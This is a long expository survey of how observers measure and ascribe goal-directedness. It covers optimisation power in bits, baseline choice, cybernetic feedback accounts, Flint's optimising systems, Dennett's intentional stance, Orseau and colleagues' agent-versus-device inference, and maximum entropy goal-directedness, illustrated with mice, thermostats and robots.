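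This average is the "expected surprise" from the discussion of active inference, with *M* as the preferred distribution. It therefore equals entropy plus divergence. The actual mouse gets cheese exactly as often as the model predicts, so its divergence is zero and its average of 0.72 bits is all entropy. The perfect mouse has no entropy and a divergence of 0.32 bits.

Wentworth points out that if the agent can't change the entropy, only the divergence is left to reduce, so pursuing the goal means making the world look like the model. He adds that we can always keep the entropy fixed by including extra variables whose values are equally likely under the model. For example, if the agent chooses whether a coin or a die settles some matter, we can flip the coin and roll the die every time and record both results. So if one of Ngo's goal-models is a probability distribution, it is also a utility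 function.

However, the bits don't measure how hard a system is optimising, because multiplying every utility by ten raises the mouse's saving from 0.6 bits to 6 without changing any of the agent's choices. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the translation only adds a constant to the utility function and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

A strong preference may also involve very little narrowing. localdeity, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, imagines a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who hates a quarter of its possible states, scattered at random, and likes the rest. Getting a state they like narrows the world from 100 bits to 99.58. Optimisation power can also be low when a preference is strong. A night watchman who prevents a fire that would otherwise happen one year in a hundred scores about 0.01 bits a year, however much everyone wants the building to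 survive. So a low score is poor evidence that a system has no goal, especially if the goal might be to avoid something rare.

### Ranking, baseline, grain and boundary

Whoever is testing the goal supplies the *ranking* of outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, though both are equally easy to press. The score reflects how rare such good outcomes are under the baseline, which may have little to do with the system's abilities. For example, an AI agent that happens to have an administrator's password can get a very rare result with one command.

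The *baseline* makes at least as much difference. Here is the same record, eight successes in ten, against five baselines:

| Baseline mouse | Chance of cheese in each run | Chance of at least 8 in 10 | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Wanders, rarely reaching an end | 0.2 | 0.00008 | 13.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.055 | 4.2 |
| Typical for its strain | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
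| Well trained | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

People often use a demanding baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that people aren't impressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find it. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress.

Random action can be too easy a baseline to beat. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that under certain circumstances the best solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple. Suppose the way out of a maze is to turn left at all ten junctions. A robot that always turns left scores 10 bits against random turning. But if the baseline is a robot that follows one of four equally likely simple rules, such as "always left", "always right" or "alternate", the score is only 2 bits.

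We can't look up the right baseline, either. The commenter with the buttons thinks finding it is the whole problem, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. In their view, someone who can already put numbers on that difference has done most of the work of measuring difficulty.

The *grain* is how finely the observer divides the outcomes. If we score each run separately, with 1 bit for a success and 0 for a failure, eight successes add up to 8 bits instead of 4.2. The 8 bits measure the chance of succeeding in those particular eight runs, while the 4.2 bits measure the chance of at least eight successes in any order. The higher number isn't better evidence of a goal, because the coin-tosser also scores higher with the finer grain, averaging 5 bits.

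How finely the observer divides outcomes causes more trouble when the observer counts possibilities instead of using probabilities, as Yudkowsky allows for finite lists. With "cheese" and "no cheese" as the possibilities, a success scores 1 bit. If we split "no cheese" into "at the wrong end", "still in the middle" and "back at the start", the same success scores 2 bits, although nothing about the mouse has changed. A fixed baseline distribution avoids this, because splitting an outcome doesn't change its total probability. The score then changes only if the finer outcomes get different ranks.

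Whether a system narrows anything down depends on where the *boundary* is drawn. Daniel C (2025), in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains that under the basic laws of physics, two different states of the whole world never lead to the same later state. A system that forces one part of the world into a few states therefore has to push the variety somewhere else, as waste heat or as records in its own memory, unless it already has information about that part that it can use. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch determines whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position gives off at least a photon of waste heat, but it counts as an improvement because we care about the switch and not about the photon.

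Daniel C proposes an objective measure of disorder: the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. This length depends slightly on the choice of computer, but not on an observer's beliefs. We still can't infer the goal from it. For example, a dealer who shuffles a new pack of cards is pursuing a goal, even though the shuffled order generally takes a longer program to print than the original.

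Drawing the boundary badly can also lead us to credit the wrong thing. *Defining optimization*, another Dovetail page, lists the bottle cap from the first section as a difficult case, because putting a cap on a bottle greatly reduces the number of places the water can go. The answer is more sensible if the system includes the person who screwed the cap on.

### Water running downhill

Water poured on a hillside ends up in a hollow. If we rank "in that hollow" above all the other places the water could have gone, the result scores many bits. We can do the same with any process that ends somewhere by choosing its outcome as the target afterward, and if that were allowed, every such process would count as pursuing a goal.

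One reply is to subtract the number of bits needed to specify the target from the score. Yudkowsky considers 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asks how we know that no mind wanted that string. A mind that wanted it would score 30 bits, but stating which string it wanted also takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the description of the result. In the same way, someone who picks the best-fitting target out of 1,024 equally plausible ones after seeing the result should subtract 10 bits from the score. This correction isn't needed if the target was named in advance.

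If the observer assumes that the mouse goes for the cheese and gets it 80% of the time, recording each run takes an average of 0.72 bits instead of 1, a saving of 0.28 bits. The observer has to state this hypothesis only once. If stating it takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the observer needs 72 runs to save that much, whereas ten runs save only 2.8 bits.

This rules out targets like "that exact string", but not "water ends up low", which is short, predicts well, and is something anyone could write down beforehand. So Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". For the water, gravity and the shape of the hill predict the whole route, including that it will stop in the first hollow even when there is a deeper one just over a small rise. "It is trying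 to get as low as possible" gets that wrong. Talk of goals is most useful when we can predict where something will end up but not the steps it will take, as with a strong chess player.

This makes the verdict depend on what the observer can calculate, and Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might have no need to treat humans as having goals. Dovetail prefers to call anything that settles into a stable state an optimiser, while reserving its interest for agents. That seems harmless as long as nobody expects the water to do what an agent would do. (Whether it would return after a disturbance is a separate test.)

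### Does dependence on a frame make the verdict arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the problem of the observer's choices much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four properties that a system needs for agency, drawn largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice the observer makes. Together the four choices form a *reference frame*.

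**Individuality.** An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might or might not count as part of the person, depending on how they use it. With a learning program, we could count the whole neural network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers. Where we draw the boundary can even change which policy is best.

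**Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own fall. To apply this distinction generally we need a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues' method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another. (The maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness also depends on which variables the observer chooses.)

The normativity criterion is that the system must have goals or norms, and the observer needs a principle to tell meaningful goals from empty ones. Otherwise, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might count as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits all possible behaviour, since no other behaviour would have scored higher.

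Adaptivity requires the system to adjust what it does in pursuit of its goals. A fixed policy gives different actions in different situations, which one observer might count as adapting. Another might say the policy doesn't adapt because it never changes.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They argue this philosophically, without a formal proof, and do not say how to choose a frame.

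A verdict can be relative without being arbitrary. The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether we measure it against the carriage or the ground, but once we choose one, there is only one right answer. Likewise, once we choose coin-tossing as the baseline, eight successes in ten always come to 4.2 bits. The analogy makes agency seem a little better defined than it is, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting a measure of agency from one baseline to another.

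Two frames can disagree without being equally good. We can reject the zero utility function because it rules nothing out and so predicts nothing. In other cases there may be no real disagreement. The person and the person-with-stick are different systems, and the two observers of the fixed policy agree about everything it does. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and such a choice isn't arbitrary.

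Choosing the causal variables and the baseline is harder, because several reasonable options may predict about equally well but lead to different verdicts. It often helps to ask what the verdict is for. Someone deciding whether an AI agent is worth buying should compare it with the program they already use, but if they are deciding whether to leave it running unsupervised, they should compare what it does with what would happen if it were switched off. The same agent could score close to zero on the first comparison and very high on the second.

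## Checking whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance

A score in bits describes a result that has already happened. It doesn't show whether the system would still have reached that result if someone had interfered, but we can test this by interfering. For example, we can lift the mouse when it is halfway to the cheese, put it back in the middle of the corridor, and see whether it sets off again. If a system recovers like this, we can predict what it will do under some disturbances, which we can't do from a mere tendency. Engineers and philosophers have based several definitions of purpose on this idea since the 1940s.

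### Purpose as control by feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out. Their classification narrows in steps:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and *passive* otherwise. They count a thrown object as passive, and also a soaring bird.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition that it is heading for.
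- Purposeful behaviour has *feedback* if signals from the goal alter it while it is going on.
- Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if the object responds to where the goal is going to be.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use "teleological" only for behaviour with *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the next movement and the movement reduces the error. Their example is a target-seeking torpedo. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but no feedback, because the strike is over before a signal from its eyes could change it. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which fits the snake only if its glimpse of the frog before the strike counts as feedback. They admit that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, and the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the definition in 1950.

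Feedback can also increase the error. Suppose each correction subtracts *k* times the error, so that the next error is (1 − *k*) times the last. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 cm shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 cm. With *k* = 2.5, the same error becomes −12, 18 and −27 cm, as the object overshoots further each time. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compare this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. These patients spill the water although they are plainly trying to drink it, so a failure to return to the target doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

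According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper's example of prediction is a cat chasing a mouse. Suppose the mouse is 4 metres away and runs at 3 metres per second, at right angles to the cat's initial line of sight, while the cat runs at 5. A cat that heads straight for the meeting point catches the mouse in 1 second, while one that always heads for the mouse's current position takes 1.25 seconds. Both cats would adjust if the mouse swerved, so we can't tell them apart by whether they recover and have to look at which way they set off.

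### Two stricter accounts, applied to a thermostat

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) tried to say what it is for a response to suit its circumstances. He called the relation *directive correlation*. A response and a circumstance are directively correlated, with respect to some later outcome, when:

1. an earlier condition affects both of them;
2. over some range of that condition, the response and the circumstance always match in a way that produces the outcome; and
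3. mismatched pairs would not produce it.

If a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, it needs 1,000 watts of heating to stay at 20°C when the outside air is at 10°C, and 2,000 watts when the outside air is at 0°C. The outside temperature is the earlier condition, and it changes both the heat loss and, through the thermostat, the heater's average output. The room settles at 20°C only when the heater's output matches the outside temperature. With 1,000 watts on the colder day, it would settle at 10°C, and with 2,000 watts on the milder day, it would settle at 30°C.

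This relation doesn't require feedback during the act, so it covers the snake. The frog's position just before the strike affects both where the frog will be and where the snake aims.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, developed the approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures he gave in 1977. Bedau sets out Nagel's conditions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that could keep it from the goal. A thermostat with a heater can warm the room from 12°C or from 18°C, and it keeps the heater on for longer when someone opens a window, at least until the heater reaches full power. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel held that the knee-jerk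 reflex isn't persistent.

Nagel also required *independence*, a condition he took from Sommerhoff. Within limits, each controlling variable must be able to take any value, whatever values the others have at that moment. If we disconnect the thermostat from the heater, any room temperature can occur with any heater setting, because the wiring links them, not a law of nature. Nagel made the same point about the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

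According to Suppes, Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws we know. In 1961 he had pointed out that physicists before Newton considered falling bodies goal-directed, because they believed the bodies were heading for their "natural places".

The thermostat therefore passes the test under all these accounts, although the earlier air conditioner example showed that the thermostat isn't sensitive to what its actions lead to.

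### Flint's optimising systems

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition that applies to a whole physical system, without first dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. An *optimising system* has:

- a **target set**, the configurations it tends to end up in;
- a **basin of attraction**, a larger set of configurations from which it tends to reach the target set; and
- a tendency to keep moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

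One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by reducing (*x*² − 2)². At each step it measures the slope at its current estimate and moves downhill. If it starts at 1 and moves by 0.05 times the slope, its next estimates are 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39, on the way to 1.414. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 2, the next step takes it to 1.2 and it climbs toward 1.414 again. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were overwritten like this.

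The basin does not include every number, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. The program never moves if it starts at 0, because the slope there is zero. With the step size above, it goes from 3 to −1.2 and ends at the negative root, and if it starts at 4, its estimates grow without limit.

His verdicts on other systems are as follows:

| System | Optimising? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
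| Builders with materials and a blueprint | Yes | They rebuild walls that someone removes overnight |
| A ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls back to the bottom, but a barrier can stop it |
| A ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can lift the ball over a barrier |
| A growing tree | Yes | It can regrow from the base of its trunk |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Shifting one ball changes where they come to rest |
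| A satellite | No | A push puts it into a different orbit for good |
| The universe | No, or extremely weakly | Nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder |

(Elsewhere he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a loop that a system settles into. The verdict in the table seems to be the right one, since the satellite doesn't go back to its old loop.)

Optimising systems also differ in how many kinds of disturbance they survive, in whether we can pick out a part that does the optimising, and in how easily we can change the target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it send the ball to the top of the valley instead. To give a tree differently shaped leaves, we would have to change the genes in all its cells at once. We can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial or tampering with the sensor. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, the room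 settles two degrees above the dial setting.

### Sixty-four cells

Consider a floor of 8 × 8 cells and a cleaning robot whose dock is in the bottom left corner. The robot can start in any of the 64 cells, with equal probability, and it always ends at the dock. The narrowing is

$$\log_2 \frac{64}{1} = 6 \text{ bits}$$

Two different robots could do this. The homing robot detects the dock and moves one cell closer at each turn. The blind robot has no sensors. It tries to move left seven times and then down seven times, and stays in place whenever a wall blocks it. It also reaches the dock from every cell.

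The two robots have identical scores until someone disturbs them. Suppose someone picks up each robot after its seventh move and puts it down in a random cell. The homing robot goes to the dock, which is another 6 bits of narrowing. The blind robot moves down and stops somewhere in the bottom row, which narrows 64 cells to 8, or 3 bits. If someone picks up the blind robot after its last move instead, it stays where they put it.

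A commenter on Flint's definition thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. The commenter is right if a "state" includes everything that affects what happens next. The blind robot's state would then include its place in its list of moves, and "top right cell, no moves left" would be outside the basin. But an observer who records only positions would never notice the list, so in practice the clause is worth keeping.

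Counting irrelevant variables can also inflate the basin, much as splitting "no cheese" into finer outcomes raised the mouse's score. If the robot starts a run with any values in ten bits of memory and then clears them, counting those bits gives 65,536 starting states and a narrowing of 16 bits.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl is plastic, since it rolls to the bottom from any side, and persistent, since it rolls back after a push. Yet few people would say that it wants to be there. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case. Nagel considered this a serious problem because he thought the term "goal-directed" would no longer distinguish anything if it applied to every process that restores an equilibrium.

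The 1943 classification excludes the ball at the first step, because the ball doesn't supply the energy for its own return. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, similarly requires "active compensation" before a process in the body counts as self-regulating. But relying on energy can exclude systems that have goals. A soaring bird that is returning to its nest and corrects for every gust surely has a goal, even though the rising air supplies the energy.

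Does Nagel's independence condition do better? Bedau thinks that it is unclear which variables have to be independent, and he tries several readings:

- **At least two independent variables govern the system.** This excludes the ball and a simple pendulum. But it lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature.
- **There are at least two independent restoring forces.** The rubber pendulum fails, but a pendulum with a steel bob passes if there is a magnet beneath it, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.
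- **The restoring forces are also coordinated.** The magnetic pendulum now fails. So does the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
- **The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces.** This excludes all the pendulums, but also most systems that really do have goals. A good thermostat makes the heating depend on the heat loss.

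In 1977, Nagel answered the last difficulty by making an exception for any match between disturbance and correction that the system itself brings about. The thermostat then meets the independence condition again, because its wiring brings about the match. But Bedau points out that the shape of the bowl does the same for the ball. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing pushes the ball back, just as nothing warms the room after someone cuts the wire. The ball therefore meets the condition too. The condition can exclude the ball only on readings that either admit slightly more complex pendulums or exclude the thermostat.

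Bedau also considers requiring the causal link between disturbance and correction to be complicated. He then describes a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum meets the requirement but has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

Bedau's own diagnosis is that the ball's return is of no value to anything. If an animal had an organ of balance made from a ball-like object in a bowl-like one, the physics would be the same, but the ball's return would be good for the animal, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. This explains well why we talk about purposes in one case and not the other. It works less well as a test for goals, because a moth may keep returning to a lamp, whichever way we move it, and be worse off each time. Bedau allows for goals that someone merely believed or intended to be valuable, but a moth probably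 has no such belief.

It may be better to count the ball as having a goal and ask how much we can infer from its return. We can predict that it will roll back after a push, but not that it will get around a barrier, as we could predict of the robot. Ease of retargeting is also informative. Someone can redirect thousands of watts by turning a thermostat's dial with a fingertip, whereas moving the ball's resting place means tilting or reshaping the whole bowl. Both are matters of degree, so they place the ball very low on a scale but don't provide a cutoff that excludes it.

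### Caps, guards and targets outside the starting set

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, the difficult case that Daniel Filan raised in 2018. The basin and the target set are both "all the water is inside", so the basin is no larger than the target set. If a drop gets out, it has no tendency to go back in.

Another commenter noticed a problem with this solution. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to keep a chess set in its present position for as long as possible, and it drops that goal once anyone moves a piece. If the state includes only the pieces, its target set and its basin are also the same. We can handle this case by including an intruder's position in the state. The intruder might be in many places, and the system responds to each of them so that the pieces stay put. The cap does nothing comparable when a hand reaches for the bottle. To see this difference, we have to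 disturb something other than the chess pieces or the water.

The target can also lie outside the set of starting states. For example, the robot's dock may be in the corridor, outside the room's 64 cells. Flint's wording requires only that the starting set be larger than the target set, but he also identifies the target set with an attractor, which normally lies inside its own basin because a system that is already there stays there. If the robot stays at the dock, we can add the dock as a 65th starting state, and the narrowing becomes 6.02 bits. If a conveyor belt carries the robot away as soon as it arrives, we can't add the dock, because the robot only passes through it. The robot may still have been aiming for the dock, just as a runner aims for a finishing line without stopping on it.

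Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to speed up from any speed, so a ranking of states describes the goal better than a set does. In other cases, we have no chance to disturb the system partway. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation has no running estimate to overwrite, and the snake's strike is too quick to disturb. We could watch whether the snake strikes again after a miss, but that tests its behaviour over several strikes, not within one.

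### Direction from outside

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea explain persistence and plasticity by something outside the goal-directed entity. In their *field theory*, the entity moves within a larger structure, called a field, which directs it without fixing exactly what it does. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient. If it strays, it is still in the gradient, which can direct it back from its new position. The sound of a ship directs a homing torpedo in a similar way.

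A torpedo may lose its way if its target ship stops its engines, even though nobody has touched the torpedo. A bowl leaves the ball inside it almost no freedom in its path, which the theory suggests is a reason to treat the ball as a marginal case.

But two kinds of bacteria can be in the same gradient, one swimming up it and the other down, and the field alone can't explain that difference. Babcock and McShea can reply that what is inside a bacterium only determines how it responds, and that it would have no direction without the gradient. That seems true of bacteria, but it is less convincing for a person walking to a house they can't see, hear or smell. McShea has extended the idea to human wants, treating them as larger structures within which thoughts and actions take place. This keeps the nested arrangement, but the structure is now inside the person, and "external" means only that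 it is outside the thoughts it directs.

### Restoring a state and anticipating one

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that returning to a stable state is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They would call a system goal-directed if it maintains the conditions for its own survival, but an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. This capacity must come from the system's own organisation, whereas a thermostat gets its target from a designer or user.

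In 2024, supporters of active inference made a similar distinction based on the *temporal depth* of a system's generative model, which is how far the model reaches beyond the present. A cup of tea passes the test of returning, because if someone reheats it, it cools to room temperature again. But how fast it cools depends only on how much warmer than the room it is now. A person who adds cold milk to avoid a burnt tongue is responding to something that hasn't happened and may never happen.

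On this proposal, the cup's behaviour is *Markovian*, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one, and the person's behaviour is not. This contrast depends on the choice of variables. If we include the person's expectation of a burnt tongue, which is part of their present state, their next action may also depend only on the present. The important difference is that the person's present state includes an expectation about what would happen if they drank the tea now, and the cup's state includes nothing of the kind.

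An observer can test whether a system predicts a disturbance or only reacts to it by giving the system advance notice. An ordinary thermostat does nothing about a cold night until the room has begun to cool, while a controller that reads the weather forecast can start heating in the afternoon. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, the controller would still apparently not be an agent, because its owner chose the temperature. But whether a system selects future states seems to depend more on whether it acts on a prediction than on where its target came from. Starting early isn't enough to show that the controller is acting on a prediction, since a timer would also switch the heating on in the afternoon. If the controller leaves the heating off when sent a false forecast of a warm night, it was using the forecast.

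## Fitting a goal to observed behaviour

We can test whether a system returns to its target only if we can disturb it. Often we have only a record of what it did, such as the mouse's eight successes in ten runs. A score in bits measures how unusual that record would be under a baseline, but it doesn't account for what else could have produced it. We have a better reason to ascribe a goal when the goal predicts the behaviour better than rival explanations do. Dennett built his account of beliefs and desires on this idea, and others have since turned it into calculations.

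### The intentional stance

With the chess computer, taking the intentional stance meant assuming that it wanted to win and knew the rules. For other systems, we first have to work out what a rational system ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. The mouse can smell cheese on the left, and mice want food, so it will walk left.

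In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict the motion of every particle but has never thought of people as having beliefs. A human overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and gear change, so the human's success looks miraculous to the Martian. Dennett concludes, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that there are patterns in human affairs that persist despite variations in physical details like these, and that we describe those patterns in terms of beliefs and desires.

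We can treat almost anything as if it had a goal, so we need to know when doing so adds something. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that it does when the goal unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and probably no chemical process is common to all these behaviours and absent from all its others. "It wants food" covers them all. A thermostat doesn't seem to meet this condition, because the same mechanism closes its switch every time.

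### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make the comparison with Bayes's rule. They call a system a *device* when we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by the function it optimises. We can describe any system either way, but one description is often much more convenient. A falling stone, like the water running downhill, is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

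Their other example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. But describing it as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. An agent in this sense therefore doesn't have to plan.

The calculation goes as follows:

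1. List some device hypotheses and some agent hypotheses, and give each a prior weight within its group.
2. For each hypothesis, find the probability of the recorded actions, given what the system observed.
3. Average these probabilities within each group, using the weights. Call the averages *M*(agent) and *M*(device).
4. If the two groups started out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

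$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record}) = \frac{M(\text{agent})}{M(\text{agent}) + M(\text{device})}$$

In the simplest version for the mouse, each group has one member. The agent is a seeker that reaches the cheese with probability 0.9, and the device moves at random and reaches it with probability 0.5. A record with eight successes and two failures has probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043 for the seeker and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 for the device. The record is about 4.4 times as likely for the seeker, so even prior odds give the seeker a posterior probability of 4.4/5.4, or about 0.82.

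The 0.9 was an arbitrary choice. Orseau and colleagues avoid such choices by averaging over every possible error rate with equal weight. The record has a probability of 1/495 under the averaged seeker, compared with 1/1,024 under random movement. The factor falls to 2.1 and the posterior to 0.67, because many of the rates in the average fit the record badly.

Now add a reflex, a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese with probability 0.9 and has no goal at all. It gives every possible record in this corridor exactly the same probability as the seeker does. If we give the seeker, the reflex and random movement a prior of one third each, their posteriors are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If we first divide the prior equally between agents and devices, and then divide the devices' half between the reflex and random movement, the seeker gets 0.62 and the reflex 0.31. In both cases the ratio of seeker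 to reflex is whatever it was before the mouse took a step, and a million more runs wouldn't change it. (An experiment that moved the smell away from the cheese could.)

A less specific device would do worse than the reflex. Suppose the device has to learn separately how the mouse responds to the smell of cheese on the left and on the right, and that the mouse succeeded four times out of five on each side. With equal weight on all rates, each side of the record has a probability of 1/30, so the whole record has a probability of 1/900. The averaged seeker gives the record a probability of 1/495, which is only 1.8 times higher, because it uses one rate for both smells. This is a small example of the unifying that *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* asks for, but the advantage disappears when the goal is compared with the reflex "turn towards the smell".

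### Choosing the prior

The verdict can depend on the prior, so Orseau and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simplicity. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the reflex hypothesis takes three bits fewer to describe than the seeker hypothesis, its prior probability is eight times as high.

One way to describe a device is to write down a goal together with a general-purpose program that works out the best action for any goal. The device description of an agent is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of that program. Describing the agent by its goal can't shorten the description by more than this, however complex its behaviour is.

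They consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time, which lowers the weight of the planning program. But agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything may now look like an agent. They propose penalising goals as well, for instance by doubling the length of each goal's description when calculating its weight. This may work, but it is hard to see why the length should be doubled rather than tripled, and the choice could change how a borderline system is classified.

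### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four agent hypotheses was that the triangle's goal was to reach a particular balloon. Each device hypothesis was a fixed rule that determined the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each group of hypotheses assigned to the triangle's moves, in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower number means a better prediction.

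| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

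The slow route to the balloon still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the change of direction, the agent hypotheses had to allow that an agent may occasionally switch goals. Without that assumption their figure was 92.1, and the device description would have scored better. An observer who assumes that a system has one goal for the whole record may therefore mistake a change of goal for the absence of a goal.

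Two of the other verdicts are weaker than they look. Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but that this loses its appeal once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems reasonable, but the calculation didn't test it, because "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals. For the random moves, the posterior of 0.92 for "device" means only that the devices predicted slightly less badly than the agents. Both groups scored worse than the 138.6 obtained by giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step.

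### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, without using priors over agents and devices. The goal must give predictions even for systems that pursue it badly. So for each level of expected utility that the system could attain, they take the policy that attains exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies form the *maximum entropy policy set*.

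The randomness keeps the model free of assumptions that the goal doesn't imply. Suppose a mouse faces three doors, two of which lead to cheese. Wanting cheese gives it no reason to prefer one of those two doors to the other, so in the model, a mouse that pursues cheese perfectly chooses each of them half the time.

With a single decision, the policies in the set have a simple form. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

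$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

Here β is the *rationality parameter*. At zero the policy is random, as β grows the policy approaches perfection, and when β is negative the policy tends to do the opposite of what the goal requires. The MEG score of an actual policy π is the expected log-probability that the best-fitting member of the set gives to its actions, minus what random guessing would give:

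$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\ln \pi^*(D \mid s_D) - \ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

The sum is over the system's decisions *D*, each made in a situation *s*_D with *n*_D options, and π* ranges over the maximum entropy policy set.

For the mouse, with utilities of +1 and −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as Wentworth's model. The score is

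$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

A perfect mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The 0.19 nats equal the 0.28 bits that an observer saved per run in the earlier example by assuming that the mouse goes for the cheese. If two of three doors are good, a mouse that always takes the same good door scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) ≈ 0.41 nats, below the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Its goal explains why it avoids the empty door, but not why it favours one good door over the other.

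MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score always lies between zero and the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A purely random policy scores zero, and a policy that is uniquely optimal reaches the maximum. Because the maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, comparing raw scores from a short task and a long one makes little sense.

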